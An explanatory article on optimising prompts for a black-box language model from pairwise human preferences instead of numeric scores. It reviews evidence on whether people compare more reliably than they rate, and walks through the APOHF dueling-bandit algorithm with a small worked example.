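# Optimising prompts from human preference comparisons instead of numeric scores

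## Choosing a prompt by scores or by comparisons

A prompt is the text a person gives an AI model, which contains an instruction and sometimes a few worked examples. Prompt optimisation automatically searches for the prompt that gets the best outputs from the model, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Most methods need a numeric score for each prompt they try, such as the share of test questions the model answers correctly with it. Newer methods need only comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs.

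Suppose a user wants a language model to summarise long reports in a particular style. The user can recognise the style immediately in a summary but can't define it more precisely than "plain, but not flat", and has no approved summaries to compare new ones against. There is surely a better prompt than "Summarise this report", but the user can find it only by judging the summaries that different prompts produce.

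The model is also a black box in the sense used in *InstructZero* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), meaning that users can only put text in and get text out. This rules out the standard way of tuning a neural network, which is to calculate how each small change would affect the output and move in the direction that helps. Users can only try different wordings and look at the outputs.

### Why the wording matters

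Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared instructions for Google's PaLM 2-L model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model got 34.0% right with no instruction and 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", but only 58.8% with a longer sentence that meant much the same. With "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", it got 80.2%. That order seems very hard to guess from the wording alone.

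In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models newer than PaLM 2-L are still sensitive to wording. They reworded the test problems rather than the instruction, and kept only rewordings that left the correct answer unchanged. One of their eight models, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as originally worded. It solved every version of 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version of 99.2%. The 38.2% figure is a strict measure, since a single mistake fails the problem and problems had about 20 rewordings on average across the benchmarks. The stronger models also lost more to rewording than they gained, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. All eight models are small by 2026 standards (7 to 34 billion parameters), so it is uncertain how far these results apply to the best current models.

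In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) compare a language model to a computer that runs programs written in ordinary language, though not always as a human reader would expect. On this view, you can only find out how good a prompt is by running it.

### The search loop

APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), introduced by Zhou and colleagues, is a simple version of the usual prompt-optimisation loop. APE gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks it to propose candidate instructions that would explain them. It scores each candidate on a random batch of training examples and keeps the best-scoring fraction. It can then ask the model for variants of the remaining candidates and repeat the scoring and selection, although Zhou and colleagues found that this added little.

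The goal has a compact mathematical form. Write f(p, x) for the model's output when it receives prompt p and input x, write y for the correct output, and let s be a function that scores the one against the other. The optimiser looks for the prompt p with the highest average value of

s(f(p, x), y)

over the available examples. Later methods mostly kept this goal and changed how the search spends its trials. OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, shows a language model the earlier prompts with their scores and asks for a better one. InstructZero, and then INSTINCT, which Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) described in *Use Your INSTINCT*, fit a statistical model that predicts scores, and so spend their trials on candidates that look either promising or poorly understood.

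Those four methods are no longer current. Score-based optimisers in use in 2026 include MIPROv2 and GEPA, both of which *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes as state of the art. MIPROv2 was developed from a method in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) and comes with DSPy, an open-source library for building software out of calls to language models. It drafts many instructions, collects worked examples from runs that scored well, and tries combinations of the two on small batches. It uses each score to update its estimate of which combination to try next.

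*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses text as well as scores to improve prompts. A language model reads a record of what the system did on a few examples, together with the score and any written feedback, such as the error message from a program that failed to run. It then works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. The new prompt joins the candidate pool only if it scores higher on those examples than the prompt it revises. Agrawal and colleagues report an aggregate gain of 13% over the starting prompts, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2.

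GEPA's project page lists more than 50 production uses, including at Shopify, Databricks and OpenAI. Dropbox used GEPA to tune the AI judge that rates the relevance of its search results, and cut the judge's error by 45%. Dropbox could calculate that error because it had something to compare the judge's ratings with. The project's slogan is "If you can measure it, you can optimize it", but the user with the summaries has no such measure.

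### Where a score comes from

Scores most often come from a labelled validation set, a list of inputs with correct answers that the optimiser uses to test each prompt. Chen and colleagues needed only 20 examples per task, and gave an output 1 point if it matched the answer exactly and 0 if it did not. Exact matching works for a task such as naming the stronger of two animals, but not for summaries, since two good summaries of the same report may not share a sentence. Longer searches also need more data. The DSPy documentation recommends at least 200 examples for a long MIPROv2 run, so that the prompt does not just fit the quirks of a small sample. Another DSPy page gives a general target of 300 but notes that 30 can already help. DSPy can also work from five or ten inputs without answers, but then the scoring function has to judge each output with no correct answer to compare it to.

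An AI scorer, a second language model that reads the output and returns a number, can do that. In *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024) doubt that this helps an ordinary user, because the scorer is unlikely to assess a prompt accurately for the task the user has in mind. Their doubt seems fair for the summaries, because somebody would have to describe the style to the scorer, and the one person who knows it cannot put it into words.

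The scorer also has its own prompt and is just as sensitive to how that prompt is worded. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analyses 50 judging prompts, looking at features such as how they describe the judge's role and how much context they give before the task. No feature consistently raised agreement between different models scoring the same items. A user who uses an AI scorer to settle the wording of one prompt therefore has to write a second prompt without a reliable rule for wording it.

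That leaves the user's own rating, say from 1 to 5. Lin and colleagues call direct numeric ratings "infeasible and unreliable", though they cite earlier work for this and do not test it themselves. A plainer problem is the number of ratings needed. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, the lightest preset makes about 1,330 calls to the scoring function on a task with 100 examples and two prompts to tune. The quick-start example on the GEPA project page sets the limit at 150. Rating 150 summaries would take a long afternoon, and hardly anyone would rate 1,330. Comparisons would have the same problem if a method needed as many of them, so any optimiser that relies on a person has to work with few judgements, whether they are ratings or comparisons.

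### Comparisons and the latent score

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better, without a numeric score. In the example, the optimiser picks two prompts, the model uses each to summarise the same report, and the user chooses the summary closer to the style. The user does not have to define the style or decide what a score of 4 means. The optimiser receives only one binary answer from each comparison, so it has to evaluate the candidate prompts from a record of these answers, known as preference feedback.

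To learn anything from that record, the optimiser needs an assumption about what lies behind the choices. The usual assumption is that every prompt has a latent score: a level of quality, for this user and this task, that nobody observes directly. Write u(A) for the latent score of prompt A. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which Lin and colleagues adopt, then gives the chance that the user prefers the output of A to the output of B:

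P(A beats B) = σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. If the gap is 0, A wins 50% of the time. With a gap of 1 in A's favour, A wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. If A is the worse prompt by 2, it wins 12% of the time.

When the gap is 1, the model predicts that the user will pick the output of the worse prompt in about one comparison out of four. Even a careful user can do this, because a language model can write a good summary from a mediocre prompt and a poor one from a good prompt, and people do not always choose the same way twice. One comparison between two similar prompts is therefore weak evidence, and the optimiser has to combine many.

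The formula depends only on the gaps between latent scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any of the probabilities. Comparisons can therefore show that one prompt is better than another, and roughly by how much, but not that either is good enough. Even if no candidate is close to the style, the user will still end up with a winner.

Another, less obvious assumption is that preferences never form a cycle, because latent scores put prompts in a single order. Real preferences sometimes do form cycles, particularly those of groups. The course slides of Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give the example of three equal groups of voters choosing pizza toppings. The first group ranks them, from best to worst, pepperoni, mushroom, Hawaiian; the second mushroom, Hawaiian, pepperoni; and the third Hawaiian, pepperoni, mushroom. Pepperoni then beats mushroom, mushroom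 beats Hawaiian, and Hawaiian beats pepperoni, each by two groups to one. No set of scores can reproduce these results. The assumption looks reasonable for one user with one style in mind, but less so for a prompt that has to please a whole department.

### Which two to show next

Fifty candidate prompts make 1,225 possible pairs, which is more than any user will compare, so the optimiser has to choose which pairs are worth showing. This is a dueling bandit problem, where the goal is to find the best option by repeatedly choosing two and seeing only which one wins. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. In the ordinary bandit problem, a gambler plays one of several machines at a time and sees how much it pays, while in the dueling version the gambler plays two and learns only which paid more.

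In both versions, the optimiser has to balance showing prompts that have done well so far against trying unfamiliar ones. Without enough exploration it may never find a better prompt, but too much wastes the user's patience on bad ones. "Best" also needs a definition when there are no payoffs to add up. The natural choice is the option that would beat each of the others more than half the time. The pizza toppings example has no such option. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, barring ties, there always is one, and it has the highest latent score. APOHF (Automated Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback), the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, takes this approach to choosing prompts.

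Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used way of training chat assistants, collects the same kind of comparisons but uses them to change the model's weights, often by first training a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer. Prompt optimisation changes only the input text, so a user can do it without access to the weights.

### Three views of what to ask for

Researchers disagree about what kind of judgement an optimiser should learn from and who should make it. Lin and colleagues want it to learn only from the user's comparisons, arguing that people compare more willingly and more reliably than they score. The Stanford slides make the same claim about people in general.

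Agrawal and colleagues argue that an optimiser learns more from language than from a number alone, so it should also receive human graders' explanations of their ratings when these are available. They are criticising numeric scores used alone, but their argument seems to apply even more strongly to comparisons used alone, which carry less information. For example, when a user picks one of two summaries, the optimiser does not learn whether the other was too long or too stiff.

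Singhal and colleagues accept that comparisons are more reliable than absolute scores, and propose that an AI judge make them. The person supplies a starting prompt and a description, in ordinary language, of a good output. This saves nearly all of the person's time, but it again requires them to describe the style they want, which the user with the summaries could not do.

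## The case that people compare more consistently than they rate

The user with the summaries could rate each one out of five or pick the better of two. Supporters of comparisons argue that the pick is more reliable, because much of what distorts one rating would distort the other equally, and so cancels out when the user looks at both summaries together. If they are right, an optimiser that learns from comparisons will go wrong less often with the same user and summaries.

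A judgement can be reliable because the same person would repeat it on another day (self-consistency), because other people would share it (agreement), or because it is right (accuracy). For the summaries, a pick is right if it favours the prompt that comes closer to the user's style. A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. People who always prefer the longer summary are perfectly self-consistent and would all agree with each other, but they would be accurate only if longer summaries were better. Agreement matters to a company that collects judgements from forty employees, but someone tuning a prompt for personal use can ignore it.

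### Why ratings go wrong

Raters use scales differently. Some people almost never give a 5, and others give one to anything without an obvious mistake. Belz and Kow (2010), in *Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation*, list several such habits, including avoiding the ends of a scale and tending to give positive answers. These habits matter when different raters score different outputs, but do little harm if every rater scores every output.

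Suppose a company is choosing between prompts A and B, and each prompt produces ten summaries. On a scale from 1 to 5, A's summaries deserve a 4 and B's deserve a 3. A strict rater marks everything one point too low, and a generous rater marks everything one point too high. By chance, the strict rater gets eight of A's summaries and two of B's, and the generous rater gets the rest.

| | Deserved score | Strict rater gives | Generous rater gives | Average of ten ratings |
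|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 3 (eight times) | 5 (twice) | 3.4 |
| Prompt B | 3 | 2 (twice) | 4 (eight times) | 3.6 |

B has the higher average score, although it is the worse prompt. Suppose each rater instead sees one summary from each prompt side by side. The strict rater would give A's summary a 3 and B's a 2, and the generous rater would give them a 5 and a 4, so both would pick A.

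A rater's score can be written as q + b, where q is the quality of the output and b is the rater's personal offset. When a rater compares two outputs, the result depends on the difference (q(A) + b) − (q(B) + b), so b cancels. When prompts are ranked by their average scores, the offsets cancel only if the raters split their work evenly between the prompts. Collecting more ratings with the same uneven split would not help, because the averages would converge on the wrong order.

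The company could also reduce the effect of differences between raters while still using scores. Assigning summaries to raters at random evens out the split in the long run. Another option is to subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores. The strict rater averages 2.8 and the generous rater 4.2, and after the subtraction A correctly comes out ahead, though by 0.64 rather than the true gap of 1. However, if the strict rater had scored all of A's summaries and the generous rater all of B's, the subtraction would leave no difference between the prompts, and the ratings could not show which was better.

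A user working alone has only one offset, so this problem disappears unless the offset drifts during the session. After reading a hundred summaries, many of them good, the user may become stricter and give a 3 to a summary that would have earned a 4 in the first ten minutes. Drift seems especially awkward for a prompt optimiser because a successful search finds better prompts as it goes along, so the user would mark the best candidates most strictly. In a comparison, the user judges both summaries by the same standard, whatever it is at that moment.

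Good laboratory evidence shows that a rating depends on what came before it. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005) review experiments in which people hear a series of tones and label each by its place in a set, such as the fourth loudest. Their answers are biased towards the previous tone, so a quiet tone seems louder after a loud one. Earlier tones have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, which fades within several trials. Stewart and colleagues know of no such experiment that lacked strong sequence effects. In *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, the same psychologists also found strong effects when people sorted items into categories instead of labelling each one. These effects are too brief to be direct evidence that ratings drift over an afternoon, but they show that people have trouble keeping a standard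 constant.

Points on a scale also have no fixed meaning. To give a summary a 4, the user has to remember what a 4 looks like, and people seem to be bad at this even for very simple things. In the experiments that Stewart and colleagues review, people who could tell neighbouring tones apart perfectly in pairs still mislabelled them when they heard them one at a time. The limit was about 2.3 bits for the pitch of a tone and 1.7 bits for the saltiness of a solution, equivalent to labelling about five pitches or three levels of salt without error. Spacing the tones more widely made almost no difference. In one experiment, people could distinguish two tones almost perfectly on their own but made many more mistakes when the same two tones were part of a larger set, so the difficulty lay in labelling the tones rather than hearing the difference between them.

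Stewart and colleagues propose that people have no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes. In their model, the listener judges how far the new tone is from the last one and adds that difference to the last tone's correct label, which the experimenter has just revealed. If people rate summaries in a similar way, every rating is a comparison with whatever the user read before. Asking for a pairwise comparison would then just let the optimiser choose what the user compares each summary with.

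This overstates the evidence. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports two later experiments that give evidence against the idea that people label items by relative judgement. The labelling limit and the sequence effects are real, whatever their cause. But tones and salt water vary along one dimension, while summaries vary in many ways, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to text. Sequence effects also occur when people judge relative intensity, so comparisons are subject to them too.

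### Thurstone's account of the noise

The mathematics of this argument goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In the account that Thurstone (1927) gives in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, an observer's impression of an item varies from one look to the next, around a typical value S and with a spread of σ. For two items,

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is how often the observer prefers item 1, converted to standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The square root is the amount of noise in the comparison. S corresponds to the latent score in the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which uses a logistic curve instead of a normal one.

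The case against ratings depends mainly on r, the correlation between the errors in the two impressions. Thurstone gives the example of an observer in a generous mood who sees slightly too much merit in each of two handwriting specimens. Both errors go in the same direction, so r is high and most of the noise cancels out when the observer compares them.

If two summaries have a spread of 1 each and a gap of 0.5 between them, the user picks the better one 79% of the time when r is 0.8 and 64% of the time when r is 0. Ratings from two different days are like the r = 0 case, because the user's mood on one day is unrelated to their mood on the other. Those ratings would put the summaries in the right order about 64% of the time, even on a scale fine enough to record each impression exactly.

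Thurstone also describes an opposing effect, in which an unusually fine specimen can make the one next to it look worse, and this lowers r. For complex items such as handwriting and children's drawings, Thurstone considers it safe to assume that r is 0. If that also holds for summaries, a comparison is no less noisy than a pair of very fine-grained ratings, and its advantage must come from avoiding offsets, drift and vague scale points. I would not expect r to be exactly 0 for a tired user at the end of a session, but Thurstone's paper contains no measurements to settle this.

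Thurstone's method depends on people being inconsistent when they compare. If an observer preferred item 1 every time, the result would show that item 1 was better but not by how much.

### Where the claim in prompt optimisation comes from

Lin and colleagues claim that people compare more willingly and more reliably than they rate. They cite one source for this, the 2012 journal version of *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* by Yue, Broder and colleagues.

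In the 2009 conference version of that paper, Yue and colleagues observe that people find it hard to put a number on the taste of food or the quality of search results, but can reliably say which of two they prefer. This observation motivates the mathematical problem, and the rest of the paper is about algorithms for solving it. Yue and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate or compare anything. For search engines, they cite a 2008 study by Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims. Joachims also co-wrote the bandit paper.

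Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims wanted to know which of two ranking methods gave users better search results. One approach is to show each method's results to different users and compare an absolute measure of behaviour, such as how often they click. Another is a paired test called interleaving, which mixes both methods' results into a single list so that clicks indicate which method the user prefers. The blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) quotes their main finding that none of the absolute measures gave reliable results with the amount of data in the study, while both versions of the paired test gave consistent and mostly significant results. Radlinski and colleagues took the idea of pairing from sensory analysis, which tests tastes and sounds, and where they say people find absolute ratings difficult.

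This is evidence for paired designs, but not quite for Lin and colleagues' claim, because the searchers never gave ratings. The absolute measures were statistics about clicks and similar behaviour, and they may have failed for reasons unrelated to how people use a scale from 1 to 5. A reader's comment under the blog post suggests that interleaving likely succeeded because each user sees both versions. People who click on everything then affect both methods equally, just as a generous rater does in a side-by-side comparison. The study therefore supports the general idea that offsets cancel, but it doesn't measure how much a person's picks improve on the same person's ratings, or whether users are more willing to compare than to rate.

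### Direct tests on short texts

Belz and Kow tested ratings against comparisons in three pairs of experiments. In each pair, people judged the same computer-generated and human-written texts for clarity and fluency, rating each text alone in one experiment and comparing two texts at a time in the other. The texts were wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs, short descriptions of pictures of furniture and faces, and Wikipedia introductions in which a system had chosen how to refer to people.

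In the comparisons, evaluators moved a slider towards the text they preferred, and further for stronger preferences. Belz and Kow measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement about the ranking to 1 for perfect agreement. They also counted how many pairs of systems differed significantly.

| Texts and criterion | Agreement with ratings | Agreement with comparisons | Significant differences with ratings | Significant differences with comparisons |
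|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, clarity | 0.543 | 0.717 | 19 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
| Wikipedia, fluency | 0.760 | 0.725 | 27 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Forecasts, clarity | 0.497 | 0.626 | 24 of 55 | 34 of 55 |
| Forecasts, fluency | 0.533 | 0.542 | 23 of 55 | 32 of 55 |
| Pictures, clarity | 0.471 | 0.573 | 7 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Pictures, fluency | 0.676 | 0.654 | 15 of 28 | 22 of 28 |

Comparisons clearly increased agreement about clarity in all three pairs. They made hardly any difference for fluency, where agreement was slightly lower in two of the pairs. Belz and Kow could measure self-consistency only for the Wikipedia texts. It followed the same pattern, rising from 0.53 to 0.69 for clarity and barely changing for fluency, from 0.72 to 0.71.

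Their explanation is that evaluators found clarity harder to rate on a scale. When people can already rate something fairly consistently, comparing doesn't add much. If that is right, it is encouraging for the user with the summaries, because the style of a summary is hard to rate on a scale. But the evidence covers only two criteria, both of which had written definitions.

The counts of significant differences are weaker evidence than they look. Comparing every pair of systems requires more judgements than rating each system, with 1,210 comparisons against 484 ratings for the forecasts and 3,136 against 896 for the pictures. More data would turn up more significant differences in either format. The forecast experiments also used different evaluators, with university staff giving the ratings and linguistics students making the comparisons. The Wikipedia experiments are the fairest test, since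 both versions had 300 trials and ten evaluators from the same student groups. In those experiments, comparisons did better than ratings on clarity but worse on fluency. Belz and Kow suggest that the fluency result may be partly due to the design, which compared each system only with the human original.

The picture descriptions are the best example of rater offsets. Evaluators rated each description on an unnumbered slider, which they used in very different ways. Differences between evaluators explained more of the variation in clarity scores than differences between systems did. When evaluators compared descriptions instead, the effect of the evaluator was no longer significant. This is partly automatic, because someone comparing two texts cannot rate both generously.

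But the evaluators who disagreed so much about the numbers still ranked the systems in a similar order. For fluency, their agreement on the ranking was 0.676 with ratings and 0.654 with comparisons. The ratings still contained most of the useful information, and an analyst could have recovered it by looking only at each person's ranking.

### Translations side by side

More recently, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators judge news translations in three formats. The translations came from GPT-4, a large language model, and other translation systems. In the standard format, the translator sees one translation at a time and marks each error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score. In the second, the translator marks errors the same way but sees two translations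 side by side. In the third, the translator sees two translations and only says whether one is better or much better, or whether they are about the same.

The standard format is much more careful than a rating from 1 to 5. It gives translators a definite procedure for reaching a score, so it should suffer less from vague scale points. The same three translators judged every translation of a given document in all three formats.

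To measure agreement, Song and colleagues worked out which of two translations came out ahead for each translator, or whether the two translations tied. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
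| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Picking the better translation raised agreement by 0.02 in one language pair and by less than 0.01 in the other. Song and colleagues report higher agreement for both side-by-side formats, but acknowledge in their limitations section that the increase was not significant for expert annotators. They think it might be larger for crowd workers.

The small gain makes sense because Song and colleagues turned each translator's scores into an order before measuring agreement, so a strict translator and a generous one could agree perfectly. This removed the offset problem from the standard format too. The remaining benefit of comparison is seeing both translations at once, which seems to help only slightly with a simple pick. Song and colleagues cite Thurstone for the view that comparisons are more consistent than absolute ratings, but Thurstone did not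 test this, and their own figures for simple picks support it only weakly.

The largest improvement was in self-consistency, and came from marking errors side by side. When two translations contained the same error, translators working on one at a time marked the same words in both 27% of the time for Chinese to English, and 45% for English to German. With the translations side by side, these figures rose to 68% and 79%. Part of this rise is unsurprising, since a translator who can see both translations is likely to notice that an error appears twice. But consistency also rose for pairs of translations that nobody saw together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Comparing may help people settle on a steadier standard, although practice could also have contributed, because Song and colleagues collected the side-by-side judgements a year after the others.

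Picking also took about 60% less time per translation than marking errors one at a time, while marking them side by side took about 20% more. A simple rating from 1 to 5 would presumably be quick as well, so this is a weak argument for comparisons over ratings. Belz and Kow report that evaluators tend to make relative judgements far more quickly than absolute ones, but they give no timings.

Neither study has a correct answer against which to check accuracy, so Song and colleagues can show only where the formats lead to different conclusions. For Chinese to English, all three formats ranked the two systems in each of five pairs in the same order, but in two of those pairs simple picks showed a highly significant difference where marking errors in one translation at a time showed none. For one English-to-German pair, one system was significantly better under both error-marking formats, while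 the picks leaned slightly towards the other system and 37% of them were ties. The picks may have missed a real difference, or translators may not have cared about the errors that produced it. There is some evidence on accuracy from education, where, according to Song and colleagues, studies have found that comparing improves both the consistency and the accuracy of teachers' assessments of student writing.

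The history of machine translation research also suggests that agreement isn't the only thing that matters when choosing a rating format. As Song and colleagues recount, the field's main annual competition began with five-point scales and switched to rankings in 2007 because people agreed more when they ranked, which is the reason Lin and colleagues give for using comparisons. In 2016 it went back to individual scores, this time from 0 to 100, which were reliable with at least 15 judgements per item. As translation systems improved, very good human translations started to score below machine ones, and in 2021 the competition adopted error marking. Both of these later formats record more than which output people preferred.

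### How often people agree when they compare

An alpha of 0.24 is low. If translators used the three possible answers (the first is better, the second is better, or a tie) equally often, and every mismatch counted the same, two people answering at random would agree 33% of the time. Two translators with an alpha of 0.24 would agree about 49% of the time, and with the 0.218 from marking errors one at a time, about 48%.

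Song and colleagues made the comparisons hard by deliberately pairing systems that an automatic quality measure could not tell apart. People should agree more often when one output is clearly better, but an optimiser faces the same difficulty late in a search, when only decent prompts remain. In the side-by-side formats, translators agreed most on the shortest passages. Song and colleagues suspect that longer passages demand more mental effort and that their length may sway the judgement. The passages averaged 32 English words for Chinese to English and 72 for English to German, and two summaries of a long report would usually be longer than that.

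Individual picks can be more accurate than a low agreement rate suggests. If there are no ties and two people each pick the better output 75% of the time, with independent mistakes, they will agree only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). People can also disagree without being mistaken, because they want different things. One translator may care most about accuracy and another about style, and each could be consistent in their own picks.

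For a user tuning a prompt alone, self-consistency is therefore the more useful figure. The closest available measurement comes from Belz and Kow's Wikipedia texts, where evaluators who compared texts scored about 0.7, with 1 meaning that they repeated their own ranking exactly.

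## How a prompt optimiser works from human comparisons alone

Even a fairly consistent user will sometimes pick the output of the worse prompt, so an optimiser can't just throw out the loser of every comparison. APOHF, the algorithm of Lin and colleagues, keeps all the answers and fits a model of the latent scores to them. Each round has four steps:

1. APOHF trains a small neural network on every comparison so far, to predict the latent score of each prompt in the candidate pool.
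2. It picks a champion, which is the prompt with the highest prediction.
3. It picks a challenger, which is a prompt that might beat the champion and whose result would be informative.
4. The language model runs both prompts, and the user says which output is better.

After the last round, APOHF trains the network once more and recommends a prompt.

### Building the candidate pool

The user starts with either worked examples of the task or a first attempt at a prompt. In their experiments with instructions, Lin and colleagues started from 100 examples. They showed ChatGPT five random ones, asked it what the instruction had been, and repeated this until they had 200 candidates. Five examples can suggest the wrong instruction. For a task about opposites, one candidate was to add "un-" to each word. The user with the summaries has no examples to give, so would type something like "Summarise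 this report in a plain but not flat style" and have a language model rephrase it many times.

With 200 candidates, a user will judge only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, so APOHF uses embeddings to learn about other prompts from each answer, not just the two compared. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A pre-trained language model produces these lists, giving similar ones to texts with similar meanings. If the user prefers the output of "Use plain English", the network will also raise its prediction for "Write in everyday words". InstructZero and INSTINCT also turned prompts into numbers, but they needed a second language model with accessible internals, while APOHF needs only an off-the-shelf embedding model.

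This relies on similar prompts having similar quality, which isn't always true, as the GSM8K results of Yang and colleagues showed. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem with the example of "stern tutor" and "strict mentor", which have similar embeddings but can lead to quite different responses. The network can learn such differences, but only from comparisons that reveal them.

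### Learning scores from wins and losses

The network is tiny by modern standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. It takes the embedding x of a prompt and returns a predicted latent score h(x). Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this loss as small as possible:

loss(θ) = −Σ [ y log σ(h(x₁) − h(x₂)) + (1 − y) log σ(h(x₂) − h(x₁)) ] + λ‖θ‖²

The sum covers every comparison so far. For each one, x₁ and x₂ are the two prompts, and y is 1 if the user preferred the output of x₁ and 0 otherwise. σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, so σ(h(x₁) − h(x₂)) is the network's predicted probability that the user prefers the output of x₁.

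Only one of the two logarithms matters in each comparison, because the other is multiplied by 0. The remaining one depends on the probability the network gave the user's actual answer. An answer given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, while one given 10% adds 2.30. Training therefore raises the scores of winners and lowers those of losers, and it changes them most when the network gave the user's answer a low probability.

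The last term, λ‖θ‖², penalises large weights. Without it, the network could keep reducing the loss on a single comparison by widening the gap between winner and loser. With the penalty, the network rates a prompt somewhat higher after one win and much higher only after more wins.

APOHF retrains the network from new random weights after every answer. This takes little compute because the network is small and there are few comparisons to train on, at most 150 in the experiments.

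### Choosing the champion and the challenger

The champion is the prompt with the highest h(x). The challenger is the prompt that maximises

h(x) + ν ‖∇h(x) − ∇h(champion)‖, with the length measured using V⁻¹

The first part is again the predicted score, so a prompt with a low prediction is unlikely to become the challenger. The rest is an uncertainty bonus. The gradient ∇h(x) shows how sensitive the prediction for x is to each weight in the network. If two prompts have almost the same gradient, any small change to the weights moves both predictions by almost the same amount, so comparing the prompts would reveal little. The network could easily be wrong about which prompt is better if their gradients are very different.

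The matrix V records what the user has already judged. It starts as λ times the identity matrix, and after each comparison APOHF adds ddᵀ to it, where d is the difference between the two prompts' gradients. The length of a difference z, measured with V⁻¹, is √(zᵀV⁻¹z), which is smaller in directions that earlier comparisons covered. The bonus is therefore largest for prompts that differ from the champion in ways the user hasn't yet judged.

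The number ν sets the weight of the bonus. Lin and colleagues use 1 for instructions and 10 for image prompts. The prediction and bonus together form an upper confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of how good the prompt could be. Bengs, Saha and Hüllermeier (2022) inspired the rule with *Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits under Linear Stochastic Transitivity Models*, where they call the challenger the champion's "toughest competitor".

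### Two rounds with four prompts

Suppose, for example, that the pool has only four prompts, and each embedding has only two numbers, one for how plain the prompt asks the summary to be and one for how lively. (The numbers in a real embedding have no such meanings.) Suppose also that a weighted sum of the two numbers replaces the neural network, so the gradient for a prompt is its embedding. In this example, λ is 0.5 and ν is 1.

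- A: "Summarise this report", with embedding (0, 0)
- B: "Summarise this report in plain English", with embedding (1, 0)
- C: "Explain this report to a friend", with embedding (1, 0.6)
- D: "Retell this report as a story", with embedding (0, 1)

Before the first comparison, every prediction is 0, so the prompts tie for champion and we pick A arbitrarily. At this point, the bonus depends only on distance from A. It is 1.65 for C and 1.41 for B and D, so C is the challenger. The user reads the summaries from A and C and prefers the one from C.

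The model now fits weights of 0.38 for plainness and 0.23 for liveliness. The table shows the predictions and bonuses after this answer and after the next one.

| Prompt | Prediction after round 1 | Bonus | Total | Prediction after round 2 | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
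| D | 0.23 | 1.30 | 1.53 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

C is the new champion. B's prediction has risen from 0 to 0.38, although the user has never seen a summary from it, because its embedding is close to C's. D has a lower prediction than B but a much larger bonus, because the user's answer showed that a plain and fairly lively summary beats one that is neither, but left open whether a summary that is only lively would be better still. D has the highest total, so it becomes the challenger. If the user had picked A, A would have stayed champion and faced D.

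In round 2, the user prefers C to D. The prediction for D drops to 0.06, since liveliness alone evidently isn't what the user wants, and the prediction for B rises to 0.67. The bonuses have shrunk, so predictions now matter more in choosing the next pair, which is C against B, the two prompts with the highest predictions.

If the user stopped here, APOHF would recommend C, which has the highest prediction among the prompts it has already shown. B could not be recommended yet, however high its prediction, because it has not been shown. Lin and colleagues compare this rule to a common practice in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that find the best input to an unknown function in few trials. The rule seems sensible because it ensures that the user has seen at least one output from the recommended prompt. The predictions of 0.71 for C and 0.06 for D imply that C should beat D about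 66% of the time.

### Why always choosing the favourites fails

With ν set to 0, the bonus disappears and the champion also maximises the challenger's formula, so the user would compare two summaries from the same prompt. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) notes that comparing an option with itself gives a coin-flip result, which contains no information about the scores. APOHF's new random weights might change the champion by luck, but the record would be no more informative than before.

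One fix is to require two different prompts and compare the two with the highest predictions. In the example, round 2 would then compare C with B. D might go untested for a long time, and if this user loved stories, the search could settle on C without ever detecting that preference.

Lin and colleagues tested several values of ν and found that 0 gave worse results, while 10 did little harm. They explain that ν affects only the challenger, so even when the challenger is a wild guess, the champion is still the prompt the network predicts is best. Half of what the user reads should therefore be reasonably good.

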